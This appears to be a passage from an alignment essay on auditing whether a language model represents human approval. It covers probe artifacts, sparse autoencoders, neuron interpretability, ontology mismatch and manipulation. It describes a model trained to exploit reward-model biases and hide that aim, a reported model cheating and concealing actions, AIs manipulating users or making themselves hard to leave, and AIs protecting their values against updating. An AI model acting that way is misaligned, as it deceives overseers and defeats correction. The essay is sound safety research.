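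In the original version, a small network that compared the two replies picked the preferred one 95.2% of the time. A linear probe on the difference between the replies' activations scored 84.5%, and a probe that judged each reply separately scored 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin concluded that the model stores preference mainly as a comparison between replies. That would have been a problem for an auditor, because the model would contain no approval of a report, only a preference for one report over another.

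All three numbers were artifacts. The test always put the preferred reply first, and the comparison network had learned to add a constant of about +1.26 in favour of whichever reply came first. If the content contributed −0.8, which favours the wrong reply, the total was still +0.46 and counted as correct. When the preferred reply came second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Scoring every pair in both orders cancels the constant and gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

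A leak between the training and test data raised the linear probe's score. Each pair of replies had produced two rows of data, the difference between the replies and the same difference with its sign reversed. For many pairs, a random split put one row in the training data and the other in the test data, and a linear probe that fits one row automatically fits the other. The leak lowered the score of the probe for single replies. For 74% of the replies in its test, the other reply to the same request was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe had learned to associate the conversation with that label, so it predicted the wrong one for the test reply.

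Shuffling the labels would probably have exposed the leak in the linear probe, but only if the shuffle swapped both labels in a pair together. Shuffling row by row would have given the two rows of a pair unrelated labels and hidden the leak. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) builds preference probes from the same kind of mirrored rows, so its probe accuracies mean little unless each pair stayed on one side of the train-test split.

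A procedure can also hide information that is there. A second version of the paper fixed the leak but cut conversations off after 384 tokens, which often removed the replies. This made the two inputs identical in 649 of 8,000 test pairs, and the scoring rule counted each of those pairs as an error.

After these corrections, a linear probe picks the preferred reply 61.5% of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9%, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. Preference can therefore be read from this model, but only weakly, partly because people's recorded choices are noisy.

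The claim about comparisons had a deeper problem, since a linear probe could never have tested it. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two replies, then

$$w \cdot (h_A - h_B) = w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B,$$

so a probe that reads the difference also gives each reply a score of its own. A nonlinear network that read both replies together did 0.7 points better than one that scored them separately, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4. Kirin had fixed in advance what would count as an advantage, and under that rule the question remains unresolved.

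### How a dictionary splits approval

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it avoids some of these problems. But its training rewards short descriptions, which affects how many features it finds.

Suppose a network represents approval along a direction $a$ and computer code along a direction $c$, at right angles and both of length one. When a character approves of some code, the activations contain $a + c$. A sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary describes this with two features, each in an amount of 1. A larger dictionary has room for a unit-length feature along $a + c$, which can describe the same activations by itself in an amount of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Some sparse autoencoders penalise the total amount, which falls from 2 to 1.41. Others limit the number of active features, which falls from two to one. Either way, training favours a separate feature for "approval of code"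 if such scenes are common enough, although the network itself has only $a$ and $c$.

As the auditor enlarges the dictionary, "approval" may split into "approval of code", "approval by a teacher" and "approval of a meal", which researchers call feature splitting. The number of approval features then depends partly on the dictionary size she chose.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary has a general approval feature and a separate feature for approval by a teacher, and the direction of the teacher feature already includes $a$. When a teacher approves, the teacher feature is enough to represent the approval, so the general feature stays at zero. Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 using spelling. A feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short" because a feature for that word already represented its first letter.

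If a builder tied a reward to the general approval feature, the AI would get no reward for pleasing teachers. An auditor who switched the feature off would see no change in scenes with teachers, and might wrongly conclude that approval has no effect there. She can catch this mistake by also computing the dot product $a \cdot h$, which still equals 1 when the feature is zero.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found no sign that any dictionary size gives the right answer. When they inserted features from a large dictionary into a smaller one, some made its reconstruction of the activations more accurate, so the small dictionary had been missing information. But the large dictionary's features weren't basic units. A second autoencoder, trained on the dictionary's entries, broke many of them down further, including a feature for Einstein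 that it split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Repeating the training doesn't rule out a result produced by the tool either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting point between training runs. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of them. An auditor who finds "approval by a teacher" in one run can't assume that the next will contain it.

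Researchers can also give features names that are too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. An "approval" feature could similarly respond to anything cheerful. Sparse autoencoders can even produce plausible features from a network with random weights, partly because text itself has structure. The auditor should therefore run her autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model too, and discount any features that appear in both the trained and untrained versions.

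All of this is evidence about the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. The network itself could have one clean direction for approval even if every autoencoder trained on it splits that direction in a different way.

### Features with more than one dimension

Probes and sparse autoencoders both look for concepts that lie along straight lines, but some concepts need more than one dimension. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples in which language models represent the days of the week and the months as loops, and the years of history as a smooth curve. A single direction through the loop of days can put Monday at one end, but Tuesday and Sunday, the days on either side of it, then get the same reading.

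A model might also represent approval along a curve, which could make one concept look like two. Suppose a network places disapproval at (−1, 0), indifference at (0, 1) and approval at (1, 0), with intermediate degrees along the half circle between them. The direction from disapproval to indifference, (1, 1), is at right angles to the direction from indifference to approval, (1, −1). An auditor who compared only these directions could conclude that the model represents winning approval and escaping disapproval as unrelated, although both are movements along the same curve. A sparse autoencoder might cover that curve with separate features for annoyance, mild satisfaction and delight.

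To find out, she needs stories with many degrees of approval. If the averages for neighbouring degrees lie next to each other and form a continuous path, she should treat the path as a single representation. She would then steer the model along it and check whether the model's predictions about Ana change gradually.

### Reading the neurons instead

One alternative to these arbitrary dictionaries is to read the network's own neurons. Researchers mostly gave up on this because neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

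In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most of these mixtures have an ordinary explanation. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, detects V shapes. Neurons also come to detect related things as well during training, so one that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says the figures depend on how strong an activation must be to be included and on what counts as one job.

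Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. The network is the same, so the difference must come from the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable. *I Can See Everything* warns against treating the 1.7% and 90% figures as directly comparable. It also quotes Cammarata as saying that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found, which is promising for anyone looking for a concept of approval. One such neuron tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative.

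Other teams have reached similar conclusions with different tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether each neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so a description like "someone approves" could pass that test without distinguishing approval from politeness.

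*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and contributes the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

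Neuron-level explanations are still far from complete. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also worries that neurons that make sense individually could mean something else together. This matters for approval, which depends on how its parts combine. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts.

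The amount of reading also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Neurons appeal to auditors mainly because they don't depend on a dictionary size or a random starting point, so two auditors who open the same model find the same neurons. Auditors also need no labels, though Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

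Examining neurons wouldn't remove splitting, however. Cammarata finds that a small image network may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. A large language model might likewise have separate neurons for approval of code and approval by a teacher. The split would then come from the network rather than the auditor's tool.

The model could still have a single representation of approval downstream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. If the vectors from all the approval neurons share a component along $a$, later layers can read approval from that one direction, regardless of which neuron fired. The auditor could then report that the model has many approval neurons but a single approval direction.

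### Before accepting "one" or "many"

If one direction seems to cover all five senses of approval, the auditor should require it to beat a classifier that sees only the wording, and to work on writers and topics left out of the training data. She should also test it on neutral stories, because a direction that responds to any strong reaction would also seem to cover all five senses.

If she finds five directions instead, she needs to know how much two measurements of the same thing can differ. She can split the stories about felt approval into two random halves and compute a direction from each with the same method. If the cosine between these two directions is only 0.3, then a cosine of 0.2 between the directions for felt and judged approval is almost no evidence that they differ. If the cosine between the halves is 0.95, the same 0.2 is good evidence of a difference, and she can then test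 whether the felt and judged directions have different effects. For features from a sparse autoencoder, she should require approval to divide into the same features at several dictionary sizes and from several random starting points.

She can also try the procedure on small networks where she has some control over how many representations form. She trains one on stories in which Ana's five reactions always agree, so nothing in the training rewards separating them. She trains another on stories in which the reactions vary independently and the network has to predict the consequences of each. If her method finds five representations in both networks, she can't learn much about the AI from it.

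She should set the thresholds before looking at the results, as Kirin did for the last comparison, and allow "unresolved" as an answer. For example, she might accept "many" only if pushing along each direction changes its own prediction at least five times as much as any other, and "one" only if a single push changes all five predictions by similar amounts. If the result falls in between, she would need more stories or a better tool, and she shouldn't attach a reward to either answer yet.

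## When the auditor's concept and the model's concept differ

The check can still fail after the auditor finds a direction that passes all of these controls, even if the probe is accurate and the model isn't hiding anything.

The auditor and the model may have different ontologies, meaning different sets of concepts for describing the world. If the model groups people's reactions differently from the auditor, its closest concept to approval may match hers in nearly every case she tried but differ in the cases the AI later encounters or brings about.

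### Four kinds of mismatch

The model's concept may be broader than the auditor's. A model that mostly has to predict complaints might have a single concept for people who won't complain, which covers Ana when she is pleased, when she doesn't care and when she has given up. If the test stories contain only pleased people and people who complain, they won't distinguish this concept from approval. A reward based on this concept would encourage the AI to wear Ana down until she gives up.

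If the model's concept of approval is narrower than the auditor's, it leaves out some of what the auditor would count as approval. A model that learned about satisfaction from online reviews might respond to delight but not to the quiet respect of someone like Ahmed, who reads a good report, nods and files it. The AI would get no reward for pleasing Ahmed, so it would focus on pleasing excitable people or try to make Ahmed more excitable.

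The model may also divide people along other lines, perhaps with one concept for people who will keep using the AI and another for people who will speak well of it. Most people who approve fall under both, so a probe that adds the two together could score very well. But Ana may keep using an AI she dislikes because her company has paid for it, and Zoe may love one she never needs again. A reward attached to the concept of people who will keep using the AI would encourage the AI to make itself hard to leave.

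Finally, the concept may be absent because the model predicts people by other means. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to any individual's preferences or beliefs. An AI with a million customers might similarly forecast complaints and renewals from group patterns. It would still take in Ana's words and the pause before them, and a probe could predict her approval from those cues. The concept would then exist only in the probe, and a reward based on the probe would in effect reward the cues.

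Real mismatches may be less tidy than any of these. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose internal categories a person wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all.

### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose the auditor tests a representation on 1,000 cases, and felt and expressed approval agree in 950 of them. A representation that perfectly tracks expressed approval will score 95% as a detector of felt approval. Only in the other 50 cases could she find that it tracks expressed approval instead of felt approval. If she checks 20 cases at random by hand, she has more than a one in three chance of seeing none of those 50.

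Suppose Ana praises only the reports she likes when she is alone, but praises every report when her boss is in the room, because he chose the AI. An AI rewarded for expressed approval will learn to deliver its reports when the boss is there. If Ana dislikes 60% of those reports but praises them anyway, the representation that scored 95% now matches her feelings only 40% of the time. The representation hasn't changed, but the AI has moved to situations where the two senses of approval usually differ.

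How far accuracy falls depends on how much control the AI has over its circumstances. If it could arrange for the boss to be there in only one case in ten, and the other nine were like the test, accuracy would still be 89.5%. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) states the general worry, a version of Goodhart's law, that an approximate measure of what people value is almost never good enough to optimise. This seems right for an AI with a lot of control, but too pessimistic for one with very little.

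*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test designed for people shows that a language model understands a concept only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. Otherwise, a high score may come from answers that don't fit any human understanding of the concept. For example, a model might be right about every sincere thank-you and wrong about every polite one, which would be very odd in an adult. An auditor should therefore look at which 50 cases the model gets wrong before she trusts a score of 95%, even though that score would mean a lot if a person got it.

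She can also write more cases in which feelings and expressions disagree. If they disagreed in half of her 1,000 cases, the representation of expressed approval would score only 50%. But she can only include disagreements she has thought of, and the AI may come across others.

### What a person's concept refers to

It might seem safer to define approval by something that doesn't depend on anyone's ontology, such as what a camera records. The trouble is that people don't much care what cameras record. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats a person as an ideal agent who chooses actions to maximise

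$$E[u(X)],$$

where $X$ is the set of variables in her world model and $u$ is how much she values their possible states. Most of these variables are latent. She can't observe another man's happiness, for example, and has to infer it from a face that may be smiling or may be fixed in a grin. Yet what she wants is for him to be happy. It isn't enough for her to believe that he is.

If an AI tries to help her using her world model, it will make bad predictions wherever she is wrong about the world. But the inputs to $u$ may not exist in the AI's own world model. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do for her.

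The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. Wentworth doesn't think there is always an answer, but he is more hopeful about natural abstractions such as trees.

Felt approval is probably real, like the tree, since Ana's feelings affect what she does. Considered approval may be more like the ghost. If the order in which Ana learns the facts can reverse her verdict, there may be no single verdict she would reach with full information. An auditor who labelled stories for considered approval would be training her probe on her own guesses.

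Having the AI ask people what they want doesn't solve the problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she notices mass graves in the news, but she can't rank it lower for a massacre that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that she wants massacres hidden. An AI that learned from Ana's reactions to reports could similarly conclude that she wants her products to fail without her hearing about it.

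### When the model's ontology changes

Even a good match between the two ontologies may not last, because the AI keeps learning. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until it works out what its old goal means in the new model.

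One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when its concepts change. In Ana's case, this would mean rewarding recorded approval. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we care about what the agent does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the goal. If $U$ assigns a value to each state $s$ in the old ontology, the value of a new state $s'$ is

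$$U'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s),$$

where $\phi(s \mid s')$ is the probability that the new state $s'$ corresponds to the old state $s$. He chooses $\phi$, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can imitate the other as well as possible. The two models should agree on what the agent will see, and on what will happen after each action.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it believes has four squares, and then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the two ends to the two ends, and matched the new middle square about equally to the two old inner squares. The right-hand end therefore kept a value of 1 and every other square a value of 0, as one would hope. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for a large ontology.

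The ambiguous square did no harm in the corridor because both of the old squares it resembled were worth nothing. A similar ambiguity about approval could easily do harm. Suppose an AI's early model has only two states for Ana, pleased (worth 1) and annoyed (worth 0), and a later model adds a third, annoyed but polite, in which she smiles as if pleased but later stops using the AI, as she would if annoyed. If the translation averages the two old values, her politeness is worth 0.5. Now suppose the AI can either get politeness for certain or try for real approval, with a 40% chance of success and open annoyance if it fails. It would choose politeness, because 0.5 is more than the expected 0.4 from trying for approval.

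A hardwired reward circuit would keep responding to whichever new representations resembled the old one, without translating between them, and those might not be the right ones.

### Translating the model or imitating the labeller

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center asked how people could train an AI to report what it knows. In their example, an AI guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering.

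The researchers imagine adding a reporter, a second output that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they know the answer. At least two quite different reporters would do perfectly well in this training:

- A direct translator finds the answer in the AI's own terms. If the AI has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those variables.
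- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

They disagree only when the evidence would fool a person, which is when people most need the reporter. *Ontology identification* is the part of this problem that remains if the AI's model is a simple probabilistic one with unfamiliar variables. The task is then to work out how those variables correspond to ours. The researchers were unsure whether this made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

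An auditor's probe is a small reporter, and the question "Does Ana approve?" has the same two kinds of answer. Errors in the labels can also lead the auditor to choose the wrong probe. Suppose Ana's feelings and expressions disagree in 50 of 1,000 cases, and her expressions mislead the labelers in 30 of those. The labels then match her expressions in 980 cases and her feelings in 970. A probe that tracks her expressions scores 98% and one that tracks her feelings scores 97%, so the auditor would keep the one that tracks expressions.

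The researchers tried several ways to favour the translator. One relied on the translator seeming simpler, because it doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning. But if the AI's concepts are very far from ours, translating them may be more complicated than modelling the human. The researchers found a counterexample to every proposal. Their standard was strict, since a method had to work for every AI they could imagine. The counterexamples therefore show that these methods could fail, not that they usually would. Christiano put the chance that some method meets this standard at perhaps 50%.

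A linear probe could be reading what an onlooker would think of Ana's reaction rather than her actual reaction. The probe is much too small to simulate a person, but an AI that predicts people well may already represent the onlooker's opinion, because it has to predict what the onlooker will do. To rule this out, the auditor needs stories in which Ana's colleague is wrong about her and the auditor knows the truth.

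### Manipulation as part of a flawed ontology

In all these cases the auditor's concept is sound, and the problem is finding it in the model. Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that some of the concepts we most want an AI to have are confused, so a better world model might drop them.

Byrnes asked where the human concept of manipulation comes from because he was worried about his own proposal. An AI with both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward might want to fill the universe with bliss and also to respect social norms. It could satisfy both desires by gradually changing the norms until people approved of the bliss. He would like to rule this out with a concept of manipulation that doesn't change under pressure.

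His answer is that we tend to treat our own feelings as properties of things, as when we call a person handsome or a nappy gross. Similarly, when an animal or a person keeps surprising us, we see it as unpredictable by nature. If its unpredictable movements reliably lead to the same result, as when a man reaches for his coffee and sips it, we say that he wants that result. We think the wanting starts in him and has no cause behind it. Each of us applies the same idea to ourselves, which produces the everyday notion of free will.

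Manipulation is then easy to define. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the press to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. Empowerment is also simple, since it means that a person gets what they want. But everyone's wants have causes. Ahmed's deepest wishes depend on his biology, his upbringing and what people have told him, and an AI that could predict him very well would see how each sentence it might say would change those wishes. Byrnes suspects that a sufficiently capable AI would come to think of people much as someone balancing a pile of rocks thinks of the rocks, without wondering whether he is letting them express themselves.

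He adds that we call influence "counsel" when we like the result and "manipulation" when we don't. People who get good at changing other people's minds seldom stop, and they describe what they do as inspiration or leadership.

Byrnes presents all this as his current guess. He also considers that an AI might keep the flawed concepts and do fine, as people do. For instance, the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still plot lunar trajectories for NASA because he wouldn't use the illusion in his calculations. An AI could likewise keep a concept of manipulation but not use it when making plans.

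### Whether the argument reaches approval

This argument leaves the concept of felt approval mostly intact. If we learned exactly which events in Ana's brain and past made her pleased with the AI, she would still be pleased, because our concept of her pleasure doesn't require it to be uncaused. A better model would also more accurately predict what she says, the rating she gives and the verdict she reaches, but that is no reason to drop these events from the model.

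The object of a feeling is less clear-cut. Ana may believe that she is pleased with the report when most of her good mood comes from her daughter's exam. A better model might divide the concept differently, representing her mood, its causes and her belief about its cause, but nothing that corresponds to "pleased with the report".

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that work on natural latents mostly uses examples like dogs, trees and gases and rarely deals with vague ones like friendship or loyalty. In the discussion below it, one commenter says that "honesty" has a judgement of good or bad built into it, which is why people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest. Felt approval doesn't seem to have this problem, because we can say that Ana approves of something without judging whether she should.

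Considered approval does have the problem, because somebody has to give Ana the full information, and her verdict may depend on how they do it. We can easily rule out drugging her or rewiring her brain, but if two complete and truthful briefings would lead her to opposite verdicts, it is much harder to say which one is manipulative.

One could define manipulation as anything that moves Ana away from the verdict she would reach by reflecting on her own, under good conditions and with unlimited time. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, though he doubts that the result of such reflection is well defined. The definition is also circular, because considered approval has to exclude manipulation, and manipulation now means a departure from considered approval. An auditor who finds a clean representation of Ana's feelings therefore can't build considered approval from it just by adding the condition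 that nobody manipulated her.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers of Byrnes's essay thought he had given up too much. One offered a definition of deception that doesn't involve free will. Under this definition, an AI deceives a person if it tells her falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. The definition is usable, and a model that predicts liars would probably have something like it. But it doesn't cover an AI that changes what Ana wants by telling her the truth. Byrnes replied that he had discussed free will mainly to show that we can't take a precise definition of manipulation for granted.

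Wentworth argued that any general intelligence must already have some notion of non-manipulation. He reasoned that it solves a problem by dividing it into smaller ones, and that each part of the system could do better on its own piece by taking over the other parts. If the parts did this, the system would never get anything done, so they must have some way of leaving each other's goals alone. He admitted that this doesn't tell us what the notion is. Byrnes doubted that brains have such separate parts. Even if Wentworth is right, the AI would have to apply the notion to Ana as well as to its own parts, and people, unlike those parts, have to discover what they want over the course of a lifetime.

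Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, suggested asking which changes of mind a person regards as legitimate. Most of us trust our future opinions, but not the ones we would have when drunk. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more. Legitimacy describes what we want from considered approval better than "manipulation" does, and an AI could learn which changes Ana would regard as legitimate, because that is a fact about her. But Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values, so legitimacy is unlikely to be a single crisp concept.

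In a further reply, a commenter described, with low confidence, an idea from the appendices to Christiano and colleagues' report. The AI would take an action only if Ana's future selves approved on the whole, including the selves that would exist after each alternative action. Suppose the AI could show her an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. Most of her future selves never see it, so they can ask what it would do to her and would disapprove. This avoids having to define manipulation, but someone still has to decide how much weight each future self gets and which ones are no longer sane. The commenter expected the approach to fail for extremely intelligent AIs if it relied only on future humans.

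Others thought people could judge what counts as manipulation. An AI that avoids whatever Ana would consider manipulative, and asks her about borderline cases, might be imperfect but good enough. The objection in the same thread is that an AI with some other strong desire would look for methods of persuasion that Ana wouldn't consider manipulative, and she would find them alarming only if she could see them from outside. This is the 95% problem again, applied to "manipulation" instead of "felt approval".

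### A model that has to predict people who use these concepts

An AI that has to predict Ana has a reason to represent her concepts, even the confused ones, because she acts on them. If Ana decides that the AI has manipulated her, she will cancel the contract, complain to her sister and perhaps sue. An AI that can't tell what she would call manipulation will fail to predict any of this, however much physics and psychology it knows.

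Today's language models are even more likely to learn what people mean by "approve", because they learn by predicting what people write. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this training plausibly gives them many human-like representations, and that they have to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early in their development. A brain-like AI might read much less, but it would have to deal with people in person, which should also teach it what they mean by the word.

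This argument has two gaps. First, Christiano and colleagues expect that even an AI with a very different ontology would predict what individuals say, so accurately predicting what people say about approval doesn't prove that a model has a single representation of approval. Second, a model can represent a concept without using it in its own plans. An astronomer can know what astrologers mean by "Mercury is in retrograde", and predict which of them will postpone a wedding, without using astrology to calculate the planet's orbit. The essay on human-like motivations also acknowledges that an AI could know what a concept means without being motivated by it, though it argues that learning the concept early makes such motivation more likely.

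An auditor could test for the second gap in a language model by looking for a direction that tracks whether Ana would call something manipulative, and removing it. The auditor would then have the model predict how Ana will react when she finds out why the AI told her certain facts, and choose which facts to tell her next. If removing the direction makes the prediction worse but doesn't affect the choice, then the model represents what Ana means by manipulation but doesn't use that representation when choosing what to tell her. The test would be worth repeating on increasingly capable models, since Byrnes's argument implies that the choice will depend less and less on the direction.

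## Deciding what a check may certify

The auditor eventually has to stop testing and write down what the builders may rely on. By then she may have one direction that passes her tests, several that work together, or nothing that still works when the topic changes. One audit helps show how far such results can be trusted, because the people who set it up knew the right answer.

### An audit with a known answer

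In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, networks that stand in for human raters by scoring a language model's replies during training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and the language model was meant to exploit any mistake it believed they made.

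The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, including rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They trained the model on made-up documents that presented these as findings about real reward models, and then trained it to act on 47 of them. It also began acting on the other five, which it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked about it.

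Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using a mix of sparse autoencoders, trick prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. One failure is weak evidence about how much access matters, but the result isn't surprising.

The sparse autoencoder helped the auditors decide where to look, because some features active during the model's odd behaviour also responded to passages about the biases of reward models. This didn't show that the model had a general concept of approval, or even of a reward model's approval. Such features may instead represent a topic the model learned from a large batch of similar documents. The approval was also a score from a machine with no feelings, so the experiment couldn't test cases where felt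 and expressed approval differ.

The teams needed a clue, and a narrow or duplicated feature can be a good one. An auditor comparing a reward with a concept needs something closer to a measuring instrument, which has to meet the five conditions for a crisp concept. She also can't count on finding the AI's aim described in its training data. If a brain-like AI came to love compliments through years of conversation, no document there would describe that.

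### Certifying several representations together

If no single feature passes, the auditor can try to certify a set of representations for the person, the feeling and its target, along with how the model combines them. From the evidence so far, this seems the most likely way for a model to represent approval.

The main strength of this approach is that an auditor can test and repair the parts separately. One part represents whose feelings count, and Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways it can go wrong. The AI may leave some people out, and be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria, or it may include teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare. Because this part is separate, the auditor can look for both errors without touching the representation of pleasure.

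The typical failure is that something important lies outside the family. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this problem for Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors. The vectors recover whatever in the model's activations goes with the emotion names researchers chose, and they miss anything orthogonal to all 171.

Peiris suspects that the model's behaviour depends mostly on how it represents its situation, such as having few options left or having a violation to hide from a monitor. People describe such situations in emotional language, so the emotion vectors would partly pick them up. The evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. While that model was stuck on a task, its "desperate" reading rose, then fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. On one impossible proof, its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings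 rose as the model confidently presented a wrong answer.

These cases don't settle much, in my judgement or anyone's, until someone runs a test on which the two explanations disagree.

A model that wrongly believed it had succeeded would show the same "satisfied" reading, and anyone free to choose the situations can explain almost any pattern after the fact. Peiris proposes a suitable test. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoder features and a tool that describes activations in words to study episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, but they reported no emotion readings for those episodes. If the emotion readings stayed flat there while features for concealment were strongly active, what matters for safety would lie outside the emotion family.

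A list of cosines can't show how much a family misses. The report found that a feature for risky code had a cosine of about 0.13 with each of its ten nearest emotion vectors. If those ten are almost parallel, together they capture less than 2% of the feature's squared length. If they are at right angles to one another, they capture 10 × 0.13², or 17%. The auditor should instead calculate the share that the whole family captures,

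$$\lVert P f \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the feature, with length one, and $P$ projects it onto the space that the family spans. She should compare the result with chance, since 171 independent directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions capture about 3.4% of a random feature.

For approval, she could remove the family's directions from the activations and train a new probe on the remainder. If that probe still predicts whether Ana will cancel her contract, and does so better than a classifier trained only on the wording, the activations contain information about Ana's reaction that the family doesn't capture.

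Errors also add up. If each of five parts is wrong in 1% of cases, at least one is wrong in 1% to 5% of cases, depending on how often the errors coincide. Even when all five are right, the model can still attach Zoe's pleasure to the wrong person.

### Tying the reward to a trained detector

The auditor could also build her own detector instead of looking for a ready-made concept. She would have people label thousands of scenes, train a classifier on the AI's activations, and base the reward on the classifier's output. The labels define the target, so she can include as many scenes of polite but annoyed people as she likes. The detector can combine scattered cues, so the model doesn't need to have a single direction for approval.

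Using the detector to assign reward gives the AI a reason to bring about scenes that the detector gets wrong. The AI also has some control over its own activations, so if the detector responded when the AI merely imagined Ana being delighted, the AI could collect reward without pleasing her.

The auditor must also decide whether to keep training the detector as the AI learns. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma and finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

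Even if she keeps adding labels, the AI will eventually reach situations where they no longer match what she meant by them, perhaps because it has invented something new. If the labellers go by Ana's face and the AI finds a way to present reports that makes everyone smile, the detector will learn from the new labels that those reports please her. This is Goodhart's law again, and each round of training reinforces the mistake in the target.

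Suppose instead that she stops training the detector. New bad labels can no longer affect it, but the AI keeps learning, and the meaning of the activations it reads gradually changes. If the direction for Ana's pleasure turns by 60 degrees, the frozen detector picks up only half of it, and after 90 degrees it picks up nothing. By then, the old direction may represent something else. Retraining Qwen as a sadistic character reduced a preference probe's transfer to about zero, so such changes can be large.

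Byrnes leans towards continued updating, mainly because human life already works that way. He also hopes to postpone part of the problem by having the AI think about new technologies before anyone deploys them, though he believes hard thinking about philosophy could by itself severely change the AI's concepts. He expects an AI to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

The comparison with people is less reassuring for an AI that has far more control over its labellers than a child has over its parents. An AI with foresight will also protect whatever it already values, so if it has come to value compliments, it will try to keep valuing them. Continued updating makes the early checks more important, because the auditor has to find a misplaced desire before the AI starts to defend it.

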